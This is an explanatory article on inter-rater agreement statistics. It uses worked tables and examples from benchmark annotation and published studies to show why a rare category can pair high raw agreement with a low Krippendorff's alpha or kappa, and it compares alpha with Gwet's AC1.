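# High raw agreement with low Krippendorff's alpha: rare categories and rater groups in human rating studies

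## What agreement scores measure and how they are calculated

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who independently label the same items give them the same labels. Content analysts measure it when they sort newspaper articles, linguists when they tag utterances, and AI researchers when they build test sets whose correct answers come from human judgment. A rater is anyone who labels or scores items, also called a coder, annotator, judge or observer.

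Raw agreement is how often raters give the same label, expressed as a percentage. A chance-corrected score, such as Krippendorff's alpha, compares that percentage with the one that random labelling would produce. Raters may give the same label nine times in ten while alpha is close to zero. This happens only when nearly all the labels fall in one category, because random labelling would then match about as often as the raters do. The remaining disagreements may be scattered mistakes, or they may come from groups of raters who apply different standards to the rare category.

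### Why benchmarks report agreement

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key. For many tasks, such as deciding whether a reply is rude or a summary is misleading, the answers are a matter of judgment. The benchmark's makers therefore ask several people to label each item and often use the majority label, the one most raters chose, as the key. A system's score is the share of items on which its output matches the key. If different people following the same instructions would have produced a different key, the score depends partly on who did the labelling.

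Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask whether data are the product of "irreproducible human idiosyncracies" or reflect properties of the items on which other people could also agree. Agreement between raters is good evidence on this question only if the raters work independently from common instructions, on something close to a random sample of the items, and are ordinary enough that a later team could find others like them. Raters who discuss difficult cases and settle them by consensus will show high agreement, but a later team can learn very little from it.

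Agreement of this kind is reliability, which differs from validity, or correctness. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes stability (one rater repeats their own labels), replicability (different raters reach the same labels) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Accuracy is the strongest of these, but it can almost never be measured, because anyone with a trusted standard for every item would not need raters. Researchers therefore measure replicability as a substitute.

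High agreement does not guarantee correct ratings. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, adds that oversimplified guidelines can also produce high agreement. Raters told to mark every message containing a swear word as abusive will agree almost perfectly, but on a poor definition of abuse. Low agreement is more informative, but raters' mistakes are only one possible cause. The categories may not fit the items, or the items may be ambiguous, in which case the problem is an answer key that allows only one answer per item.

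### Raw agreement, and two figures that share its name

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs, across all items, that gave the same label. With two raters, this is the share of items on which they agree. With three or more, an item gets partial credit when only some of its raters agree.

Take an invented case. Three raters score ten online comments as 1 (civil), 2 (rude) or 3 (abusive), and rater C skips comment 9.

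| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |

Comment 9 has one pair of raters and the other nine comments have three each, which makes 28 pairs. The two raters gave the same label in 20 of those pairs, so raw agreement is 71%. Papers also use "agreement" for two other figures that can be calculated from the same table. One is the percentage of comments that received the same label from everyone who rated them, which is 60% here. The other is the percentage of ratings that match the majority label of their comment, which is 86% (25 of 29).

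When three raters label every item using two categories, the share of unanimous items determines both raw agreement and the match with the majority. On each split item, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, and two of the three ratings match the majority. If the raters are unanimous on 70% of items, raw agreement is 80% and the match with the majority is 90%. The match with the majority overstates agreement the most, because each rater's own rating helps determine the majority it is compared with. Three people labeling items by tossing fair coins would match their own majority 75% of the time on average, while their raw agreement would be 50%.

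### Correcting for chance

Even honest raw agreement is hard to compare across studies. Two raters who label at random, using every category equally often, will agree on half the items if there are two categories and on a third if there are three. An uneven mix of labels pushes the figure up as well. Artstein and Poesio show that the best-known remedies share one form. Write A for raw agreement and E for expected agreement, the raw agreement that would arise if the labels given were paired at random. Then

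score = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The denominator is how far the raters could exceed chance agreement, and the numerator is how far they did. The score is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as randomly paired labels would, and negative when they agree less often than that. Because E depends on how often each label occurs, a rare category can lower the score while A stays high.

The named coefficients differ in whose label distribution they use to calculate E. A label distribution is how often a rater, or a group of raters, uses each category.

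Cohen's kappa is for two raters and keeps their distributions separate. It multiplies the two raters' shares for each category and adds the products to get E, the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa works with any fixed number of ratings per item. It pools all the ratings into one distribution, and E is the sum of the squared category shares. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, an older two-rater coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha pools the ratings too, but it does not pair any rating with itself, which makes E slightly smaller in small samples. It also accepts missing ratings.

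Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One rater labels 30 as statements and the other labels 40, and they agree on 70 utterances. The table shows the value of each coefficient for this example, with alpha calculated from the same counts.

| Coefficient | Label distribution behind E | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own | 0.540 | 0.348 |
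| Fleiss' kappa (here Scott's pi) | All ratings pooled | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All ratings pooled, no rating paired with itself | 0.543 | 0.344 |

So James is wrong that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters and unordered categories. The two values are often close, as they are here, but they differ more when the raters use the categories at different rates.

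Which notion of chance is right has been a long quarrel. Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's kappa accepts each rater's peculiar habits as part of the baseline, so that a systematic difference between raters can raise the score. Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds. In their view Cohen's version asks about chance agreement between these particular raters, and the pooled versions ask about chance agreement between arbitrary ones. For a benchmark the pooled versions look like the better fit, since its raters stand in for others who might have done the job. (Gwet's AC1, a further chance-corrected score, computes E on another principle altogether.)

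### Alpha by hand

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates alpha from a coincidence matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each category. Each cell holds the number of times those two labels were paired within an item. The matrix does not record which rater gave which label.

The coincidence matrix for the ten comments counts every ordered pair of ratings that different raters gave the same comment. A comment with m ratings has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair adds 1/(m − 1) to its cell, so the comment adds m to the matrix in total. Comment 1, with three 1s, has six pairs of 1 with 1. Each adds a half, for a total of 3 in the cell for 1 with 1. Comment 4, with labels 1, 1 and 2, adds 1 to each of the cells for 1 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 1. Comment 9 has only two ratings, both 3, so each of its two ordered pairs adds 1, for a total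 of 2 in the cell for 3 with 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| **2** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | 14 | 8 | 7 | 29 |

The margins, which can be used to check the calculation, are 14 ratings of 1, eight of 2 and seven of 3, for a total of 29. A comment with only one rating would have been excluded because a single rating can't form a pair. Krippendorff's own example excludes one rating for this reason, leaving 40 usable ratings out of 41.

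Matches lie on the diagonal, so A = (11 + 5 + 5)/29 = 0.724. For E, imagine all 29 ratings in a bag and draw two without putting the first back. The chance that they match is

E = (14 × 13 + 8 × 7 + 7 × 6) / (29 × 28) = 280/812 = 0.345

and alpha is (0.724 − 0.345)/(1 − 0.345) = 0.579. The raters achieved a little under three-fifths of the agreement that chance left open.

A is 0.724, while counting pairs gave 20/28 = 0.714, because of the missing rating. Nørregaard and Derczynski (2022), in *Sparse Probability of Agreement*, treat raw agreement as a weighted average over items and show that alpha's version weights each item by its number of ratings. Counting every pair once gives fully rated items more weight than that, and a simple average over the ten comments gives 0.733. With no ratings missing, all three values would be equal. Nørregaard and Derczynski also show that deleting ratings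 at random leaves the expected value of raw agreement unchanged, but this stops being true if raters tend to skip the hard items.

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings on every item, so calculating it here would mean excluding comment 9. On the remaining nine comments, kappa is 0.51 and alpha is 0.53. The difference comes from alpha's small-sample correction and shrinks towards zero as the number of ratings increases.

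### When the categories have an order

So far, ratings of 1 and 3 have counted as one disagreement, the same as ratings of 1 and 2. This is right for unordered (nominal) categories, but on a scale from civil to abusive it ignores the size of the disagreement. Two raters who choose "civil" and "abusive" disagree more than two who choose "rude" and "abusive".

Alpha handles this through a distance function, a rule that assigns a size to each kind of disagreement. Its general form is

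alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

which, with a distance of 1 for every mismatch, is the calculation above in other words. For ordinal data Krippendorff measures the distance between two ranks by counting the ratings that lie between the middle of one category and the middle of the other, and then squares the result. From 1 to 2 that is half of 14 plus half of 8, or 11, and the square is 121. From 1 to 3 it is half of 14, all 8 of the ratings in between, and half of 7, which makes 18.5.

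Only mismatches matter now, and because the matrix is symmetrical, we only need the cells on one side of the diagonal. The expected count for two labels is the product of their totals divided by 28, which is one less than the number of ratings.

| Labels that met | Observed | Expected | Nominal distance | Ordinal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 121 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 56.25 |
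| 1 and 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 342.25 |

With nominal distances, observed disagreement is 4 and expected disagreement is 9.5, so alpha is again 0.579. With ordinal distances, the sums are 640.5 and 1,794.4, and alpha rises to 0.643. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from comment 10, which rater C scored 3 and two other raters scored 1. If C had given it a 2, nominal alpha would have fallen slightly, from 0.579 to 0.576, while ordinal alpha would have risen from 0.643 to 0.746.

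The gap between nominal and ordinal alpha can be much wider in real data. Hayes and Krippendorff had five raters judge 40 newspaper articles about an election, on a four-point scale from the challenger as a sure loser to the challenger as a likely winner. Not every rater judged every article. Nominal alpha was 0.48 and ordinal alpha was 0.76, because raters who disagreed were mostly one step apart. An alpha published without its distance function is therefore hard to interpret. The function also has to suit the labels. Topic names have no order, so an ordinal alpha for them would depend on the order in which someone listed the topics.

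### Recovering expected agreement from two published figures

Papers often give raw agreement and alpha and leave out E, which is the number that links them. The general form can be turned round. Multiplying both sides of alpha = (A − E)/(1 − E) by 1 − E gives alpha − alpha × E = A − E, and collecting the terms in E gives

E = (A − alpha) / (1 − alpha)

If a benchmark's documentation reports 90% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.10, the agreement expected by chance is E = (0.90 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.89. Randomly pairing the same labels would produce agreement about 89% of the time, one percentage point less than the raters achieved.

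The result holds only if both figures are nominal and cover the same rater pairs. In the newspaper study, raw agreement is 0.627, calculated from the coincidence matrix that Hayes and Krippendorff print. Combining it with nominal alpha gives an E of 0.29, which agrees with their matrix of expected coincidences. Combining it with ordinal alpha gives −0.55, which is impossible because E is a share of pairs and can't be negative. A mismatch in coverage is harder to spot. Some projects calculate alpha on a subset that several people labelled and raw agreement on a larger or later batch, and the formula then gives an E that doesn't apply to either.

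Using the wrong kind of "agreement" for A similarly distorts E. For the ten comments the true E is 0.345, but the 60% unanimity figure would give 0.05 and the 86% match with the majority would give 0.67. The 0.05 is clearly wrong, because E cannot fall below about one divided by the number of categories, which is about a third here, but 0.67 looks plausible. Where ratings are missing, A also needs alpha's weighting by the number of ratings, although the other two weightings shift E by only about 0.02 in the ten comments.

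Rounding has little effect on the calculated E when raw agreement is high and alpha is low. If A is reported as 0.90 and alpha as 0.10, the true E lies between 0.88 and 0.90. Rounding matters more when alpha is high. If A is reported as 0.97 and alpha as 0.90, the true E could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. The same formula works for Cohen's kappa with a single pair of raters, where it gives kappa's own E, but it fails for a kappa averaged over several pairs.

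### The 0.667 and 0.800 thresholds

Alpha has no natural pass mark. The usual convention, which goes back to Krippendorff's work on content analysis, is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. The ratings of the ten comments fall below 0.667 on both nominal and ordinal alpha. Ordinal alpha would reach the tentative band if rater C had scored one comment one step lower, so a small change in a single rating can move a sample of this size across a threshold.

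Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook. He was writing for analysts who coded two variables by hand and then looked for a correlation between them. He observed that such correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8, provided the disagreement was random noise. Computational linguists later adopted the number for other coefficients and other uses, mostly without this condition.

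Krippendorff and Hayes tie the minimum acceptable alpha to the demands of the research problem rather than treating it as fixed. They say an ordinal alpha of 0.76 means "serious trouble" for a study that needs 0.800, but little risk for one that needs only 0.700. Using a benchmark to choose between two systems that differ by a single point requires more reliable labels than using it to screen out a system that fails half the items.

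Whether rater errors are random matters more than the exact agreement threshold. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known true labels in five categories, corrupted the labels to simulate human error, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low values of Cohen's kappa. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned that pattern, and at low enough kappa it scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. Where the features predicted the true labels only weakly, this inflation could appear even at a kappa above 0.8, the usual threshold.

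## Why a rare category lowers alpha when raters mostly agree

When nearly all labels fall in one category, alpha can be close to zero despite high raw agreement. The size of the drop depends on how rare the other category is and how often the raters disagree. For yes/no labels, a short formula gives the size of the drop.

Lopsided labels are common in AI safety work. For example, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models that rate other models' replies, describes a question about refusals whose answer is almost always "no" in some settings.

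### The formula for a yes/no label

Let d be observed disagreement, the share of rater pairs that gave different labels, and let p be the base rate, here the share of all ratings that are "yes". Draw two ratings at random. The chance of a yes followed by a no is p(1 − p), and the chance of a no followed by a yes is the same. Expected disagreement is therefore 2p(1 − p), and

alpha ≈ 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

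This is an approximation because alpha never pairs a rating with itself. For two raters, Krippendorff's exact form is 1 − (n − 1) × o / (n₀ × n₁), where n is the number of ratings, o is the number of items on which the raters disagree, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of no and yes ratings. With 100 items, the approximate and exact values usually differ by less than 0.01.

Expected disagreement is greatest when yes and no are equally common, and it shrinks quickly as one becomes rare. The table shows how this affects alpha when two raters label 100 items.

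| Base rate | Expected disagreement | Alpha lost per disagreement | Raw agreement needed for an alpha of 0.800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.020 | 90.0% |
| 20% | 32% | 0.031 | 93.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 0.055 | 96.4% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.105 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.503 | 99.6% |

At a base rate of 1%, two raters who each rate 100 items give only two yes ratings between them. Alpha is 1 if both fall on the same item and below zero if they fall on different items.

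A very common label lowers alpha just as a very rare one does, because swapping p and 1 − p in the formula doesn't change the result. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of the harm that QAnon does to relationships, compared a language model's labels with a human rater's on 100 posts. The model and the rater agreed about sadness in 90% of the posts, but Cohen's kappa was 0.26. Sadness was present in 96% of the posts, and expected agreement was about 0.865.

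The formula can also be used to estimate raw agreement when a paper doesn't report it. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 11.8% of the answers to one yes/no question were "yes", and Fleiss' kappa, which is almost the same as alpha in a large sample, was 0.411. The formula then gives raw agreement of about 88%. If yes and no had been equally common, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.75.

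### Three tables with 90% raw agreement

In each of these invented tables, two raters label 100 items and disagree on ten of them.

| Table | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Base rate | Expected agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50% | 0.497 | 0.80 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 10% | 0.819 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 0.905 | −0.05 |

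The raters disagreed ten times in each table. Random pairing would produce about 50 disagreements in table A, about 18 in table B, and between nine and ten in table C. The raters' ten disagreements are a fifth of the number expected by chance in table A, more than half of it in table B, and very slightly above it in table C.

The yes ratings explain the difference. Table A has 100 of them, and the other rater also said yes in 90 cases. Table B has 20, and the other rater matched 10. Table C has 10, and the other rater matched none, so the raters agreed only on items they both marked "no". Someone who marked every item in table C "no" without reading it would have agreed with either rater 95% of the time, more often than the two raters agreed with each other.

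These tables also show the range of alpha possible with 90% raw agreement on a yes/no label, from about −0.05 to about 0.80. Alpha is highest when the base rate is 50% and lowest when it is 5% or 95%. The base rate can't be more extreme than that because the ten disagreements require ten yes ratings and ten no ratings.

Real data can look like table C. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, reports negative alphas on criteria where raters almost never deducted points and the few deductions fell on different pieces of work. *Reliability and Measurement Error*, a medical textbook chapter, gives a simpler, invented example in which two radiologists each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal, with no overlap. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, but alpha is −0.02.

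If nobody chooses the rare category, raw agreement is 100% but alpha is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Such data contain no evidence that the raters would recognise an instance of that category.

### The same raters on two samples

The raters in tables A and C may differ in skill as well as in what they were given to label. To separate the two, suppose that every item has a true answer and that each rater catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Suppose too that the raters err independently. They label two samples of 100 items, one in which half the items are true cases and one in which 5% are. On average, they would produce these figures:

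| | Half true cases | 5% true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of "yes" ratings | 42.5% | 8.75% |
| Raw agreement | 79% | 89% |
| Alpha | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Yes ratings that the other rater matched | 76% | 39% |
| Yes ratings that were correct | 94% | 46% |

The raters are equally careful in both samples, yet raw agreement rises by ten percentage points while alpha falls by more than a third. Raw agreement rises because these raters find true cases harder than other items. They disagree on 32% of true cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 9.5% of other items (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so they disagree less often in a sample with fewer true cases. Alpha falls because expected disagreement drops by two-thirds, from 49% to 16%, while observed disagreement only roughly halves, from 21% to 11%.

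Statisticians dispute whether alpha's fall is a defect, and the last row of the table bears on that question. In the second sample, the raters could wrongly flag 95 items and rightly flag only five, so more than half of their yes ratings are mistakes. The raters were just as careful as in the first sample, but their yes ratings are less likely to be correct.

As a category gets rarer, alpha can fall while raw agreement stays the same or falls too. *Inter-Rater Reliability* (Gwet, 2002) describes raters who are right 90% of the time on both true cases and other items. Their raw agreement is 82% however common true cases are. Cohen's kappa is 0.64 when half the items are true cases, 0.39 at 10%, 0.25 at 5% and 0.07 at 1%. Scott's pi, which is alpha without the small-sample correction, takes the same values. If the raters had been more accurate on true cases than on other items, raw agreement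 would also have fallen as true cases became rarer.

Comparing alphas from samples with different base rates therefore doesn't show which team of raters was better. A project that fills its agreement sample with suspected cases will report a higher alpha than the same raters would get on ordinary traffic, and that alpha is weak evidence of how reliable the labels are in a dataset drawn from that traffic.

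Dividing a dataset has a similar effect. Table B and its mirror image, in which 85 items are "both yes" and five are "both no", each have an alpha of 0.45. Combining them gives 200 items, with 90 in each agreeing cell and ten in each disagreeing cell, and alpha rises to 0.80 although no label has changed. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark on removing sensitive details from text, had this problem when it examined where its raters disagreed. It calculated alpha separately for passages that should nearly always be redacted and for the harmless passages between them. Almost all the labels within each group were the same, so alpha was low in both even where raw agreement was high. The paper reports these figures only to demonstrate the problem and uses a different measure.

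With more than two categories, a respectable overall score can hide disagreement on a rare category if raters agree on a common one. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which generalises Fleiss' kappa, therefore advises checking each category's own score.

### The two paradoxes of Feinstein and Cicchetti

The standard account of the problem comes from medicine. In *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990), Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which Cohen's kappa behaves unexpectedly. A rare category can make kappa low even when raw agreement is high. Kappa can also be higher when two raters use the categories at different rates than when they use them at similar rates.

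*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both with tables of 100 items. The last column shows alpha, calculated here from the same counts.

| | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and no about equally common | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Yes much more common | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
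| Both raters prefer yes | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| One prefers yes, the other no | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The first two rows show the first paradox, and alpha matches kappa in both to two decimal places. The last two rows show the second paradox. The raters say yes to 60 and 70 items in the third row, and to 60 and 30 in the fourth. Kappa is twice as high in the fourth row, although Gwet observes that most researchers would expect raters with more similar yes counts to score higher.

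Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, shows how both paradoxes follow from a single equation. Let A be raw agreement. Let P be the number of "both yes" items minus the number of "both no" items, divided by the total, and let B be the difference between the two kinds of disagreement, also divided by the total. Then

kappa = (2A − 1 − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

When agreement is imperfect, a larger P (one category dominating) lowers kappa, and a larger B (one rater saying yes more often than the other) raises it. With B set to zero, the equation reduces to the base-rate formula for alpha. *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (Hertzberg, Xu and Haber, 2006) makes the same point about Scott's pi, which doesn't change when one rater says yes in more of the disagreements.

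Alpha still rises from 0.13 to 0.20 between the last two rows, because the base rate moves from 65% to 45%, which is closer to an even split. The rest of kappa's rise comes from the lopsided disagreements, 35 one way and five the other. With 20 each way, kappa would have been 0.19.

In the extreme case, one rater puts every item in the same category. Expected agreement for Cohen's kappa then equals raw agreement, so kappa is exactly zero however high that agreement is. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports this in several subsets of its data, where one of the two raters chose the common category every time. Alpha would be slightly negative here. If one rater says no to all 100 items and the other says yes to ten of them, alpha is −0.05, the same as in table C, because alpha does not depend on which rater gave which label.

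Both effects can be present in the same data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. Raw agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.74 on whether a trial was of good or poor quality, and 42% of those ratings were "poor". They report agreement of 84% but a kappa of 0.04 on whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator had chosen "community" four times, another never, and the third six times.

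The 84% seems to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed (48 of 57). Ten "community" ratings can cause at most 20 disagreements among the 171 pairs of ratings, so raw agreement must be at least 88%. If the evaluators split on the other nine trials, it was 89%. The question with slightly higher raw agreement therefore had a much lower kappa.

Zec and colleagues also note that a category may dominate because of the items or because of the raters. For example, trials that randomise whole communities are probably just uncommon. But on a third question, about study design, they suspect that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs and chose the familiar one instead. So the p in the formula, which is the share of labels given, may differ quite a bit from the true share of cases.

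### Fourteen labelling tasks from political science

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) includes 14 real tasks that differ in base rate but share the same raters. Its main aim was to compare language models with people. Each task uses one concept from a published political science study that sorts texts into categories, and a random sample of 100 texts from that study's original collection. The three authors, all PhD students in political science, labelled every text yes or no, using written instructions based on the published articles and without discussing difficult cases.

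The table lists the tasks by raw agreement. The last column shows the share of ratings that went to the rarer label. The paper doesn't report this share, so it is calculated from the other two columns with the base-rate formula and is accurate to within about a percentage point. The formula gives the same result whether the rarer label is yes or no.

| Study and concept | Raw agreement | Alpha | Share of rarer label |
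|---|---|---|---|
| Feltovich and Giovannoni, negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.869 | 5% |
| Bush and Clayton, taxes | 93.3% | 0.745 | 15% |
| Thrall, commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.372 | 9% |
| Mattingly and colleagues, Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.392 | 10% |
| Clark and Dolan, fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.734 | 34% |
| Arias, climate security | 87.3% | 0.431 | 13% |
| Blumenau and Lauderdale, finance | 86.0% | 0.639 | 26% |
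| Parthasarathy and colleagues, fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.382 | 14% |
| Jung, moral rhetoric | 84.7% | 0.460 | 17% |
| Blaydes and colleagues, art of rulership | 75.3% | 0.363 | 26% |
| Lacombe, gun control | 72.0% | 0.411 | 39% |
| Gilardi and colleagues, smoking ban enforcement | 70.0% | 0.224 | 26% |
| Schub, adversary domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.266 | 43% |
| Osnabrügge and colleagues, emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.022 | 35% |

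The clearest comparison is between Clark and Dolan's task and Arias's. Raw agreement was almost the same, 88.0% in Clark and Dolan's task and 87.3% in Arias's, but alpha was 0.734 and 0.431 respectively. The rarer label made up about 34% of the ratings in Clark and Dolan's task and 13% in Arias's, and this difference explains nearly all of the gap in alpha. If the raters had disagreed just as often about Arias's texts but had used the two labels in Clark and Dolan's proportions, alpha would have been about 0.72.

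The seven tasks with raw agreement between 84% and 90% show the same pattern. Their alphas range from 0.372 to 0.734 and rise with the share of the rarer label, except for fund allocation. Thrall's task has a lower alpha than Lacombe's, even though its raw agreement is 90.0% and Lacombe's is 72.0%.

Nakamura and colleagues point to four tasks, from Arias, Mattingly, Parthasarathy and Thrall, in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. All four have raw agreement above 85% and an alpha below 0.45, which the researchers attribute partly to class imbalance. They add that their own procedure may also have lowered the scores, since the raters had no training, practice round or chance to reconcile their readings.

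### A rare category with a high alpha

The task from Feltovich and Giovannoni has the rarest label of all 14 and also the highest alpha. In the original study, laboratory subjects played politicians and wrote campaign messages, and raters decided whether each message attacked the opponent. The rarer label took only about 5% of the ratings, or about 16 of 300. Raw agreement was 98.7%, which means the three raters split on two of the 100 messages. Observed disagreement was 1.3% and expected disagreement was about 10%, so alpha was 0.869.

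Class imbalance made each disagreement lower alpha more, but did not by itself make alpha low. Each split message lowered alpha by about 0.066, five times as much as it would have with equal numbers of yes and no ratings. A third split would have brought alpha to about 0.80, and a fourth would have brought it well below that. Alpha stayed high because the raters almost never disagreed about the rare label, perhaps because an attack on an opponent is easy to recognise.

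Alpha can also be low without a rare category. In Schub's task, the two labels were almost equally common, but alpha was only 0.266 because the raters disagreed in 36% of pairs. Rewriting the instructions later raised alpha considerably. In the emotive rhetoric task, the base rate was about 35% and alpha was below zero. Raw agreement was 53%, roughly what random pairing would have produced.

An explanation based on class imbalance therefore needs checking against the figures. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand personal relationships, reports an alpha of 0.643 and exact agreement of 86% on one of its six dimensions. It attributes the low alpha to severe class imbalance and concludes that the labels are consistent in practice. If both figures treat the categories as nominal and cover the same rater pairs, expected agreement was about 0.61. Expected agreement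 is at least the square of the largest category's share, so no category received more than about 78% of the ratings. The imbalance was moderate at most, and a good part of the gap between alpha and 1 comes from raters disagreeing in about one pair out of seven.

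## Whether the low score is a fault of the coefficient, and what to calculate beside it

Statisticians have argued for decades over whether a low alpha beside high raw agreement is a flaw in alpha or correctly indicates a problem with the labels. Much of the argument is about which agreement to measure. When one category is rare, alpha is close to the agreement on that category alone, while Gwet's AC1, the best-known alternative, is close to the agreement over all items. Anyone checking a benchmark can calculate both, as well as the agreement on the rare category directly.

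### The case for alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, was concerned with whether people can rely on the data. In his account, alpha is zero when raters can't tell the items apart or when they assign labels at random. He doesn't distinguish between the two cases because the data are equally useless in both. If nearly every label is "no", there is little evidence that the raters can recognise a "yes". Similarly, if two smoke alarms stay silent for a month in a house without a fire, their agreement doesn't show whether either can detect smoke. Krippendorff therefore wants the sample of items to be large enough to represent the diversity of what the researcher is studying.

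Medical statisticians make a more exact version of this argument. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, define reliability as how well an assessment can distinguish between patients in a population. They note that in large samples kappa is close to the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between patients. When patients are more alike, the same amount of rater error makes up a larger share of that variation, so kappa is lower.

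Each rater in the previous section's example has a 0.80 chance of saying yes to a true case and a 0.05 chance of saying yes to any other item. Their alpha was 0.58 when half the items were true cases and 0.34 when 5% were. The variance of the chance of a yes across items is 0.141 in the first sample and 0.027 in the second. The raters' inconsistency adds 0.104 and 0.053 to the variance of the labels. Dividing the variance between items by the total gives 0.58 and 0.34 again. A label in the second sample therefore gives less information about how one item differs from another.

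### The case against alpha

Alpha's critics start from the formula that chance-corrected scores share. Rearranged, it reads

A = E + (1 − E) × score

Taken literally, this describes raters who agree by luck on a share E of the items and use their judgment only on the rest. *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2016; first published in 2013) examines 22 agreement measures and discusses 13 paradoxes that follow from such assumptions. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the imagined procedure with marbles. For each item, two raters each draw a marble, label the item at random if the colours match, and judge it honestly if they don't. In table C, where 95% of the labels are "no", the colours would match for about 90 of the 100 items, and the raters would read only the other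 ten.

Real raters guess reluctantly and mostly on hard items, so critics argue that alpha's correction for chance removes a great deal of agreement that did not come from guessing.

This is a good objection to calling E "the agreement that happened by chance", but alpha doesn't depend on that claim. E is also how often the labels would match if someone shuffled them among the items, which is a useful comparison however the raters chose their labels. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret as a ratio of disagreements, like the earlier comparison of table C's ten disagreements with the nine or ten expected.

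A fairer complaint is that a fixed pass mark, such as 0.800, favours studies whose categories are evenly divided. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) make this complaint in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, arguing that such a pass mark makes the world look "flatter" than it is. A project on a rare harm needs much higher raw agreement to pass than one on an evenly split topic.

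### Gwet's AC1

Gwet kept the general formula and changed E. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of his handbook, he presents the result as a "paradox-resistant" alternative to kappa. For a yes/no label with base rate p, expected agreement under AC1 is

E₁ = ½ × p(1 − p)/¼ = 2p(1 − p)

and AC1 = (A − E₁)/(1 − E₁). The ½ is how often two raters would agree if both guessed between yes and no. The fraction is Gwet's estimate of how often a rater guesses at all, which is the variance of the labels divided by the largest value it could take. The reasoning is that harder items produce more varied labels. At a base rate of 10% the estimate is that raters guess on 36% of items, so E₁ is 0.18. At 5% they guess on 19%, and E₁ is 0.095.

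With more than two categories, if p is a category's share, E₁ is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. Zec and colleagues note that E₁ cannot exceed 0.5.

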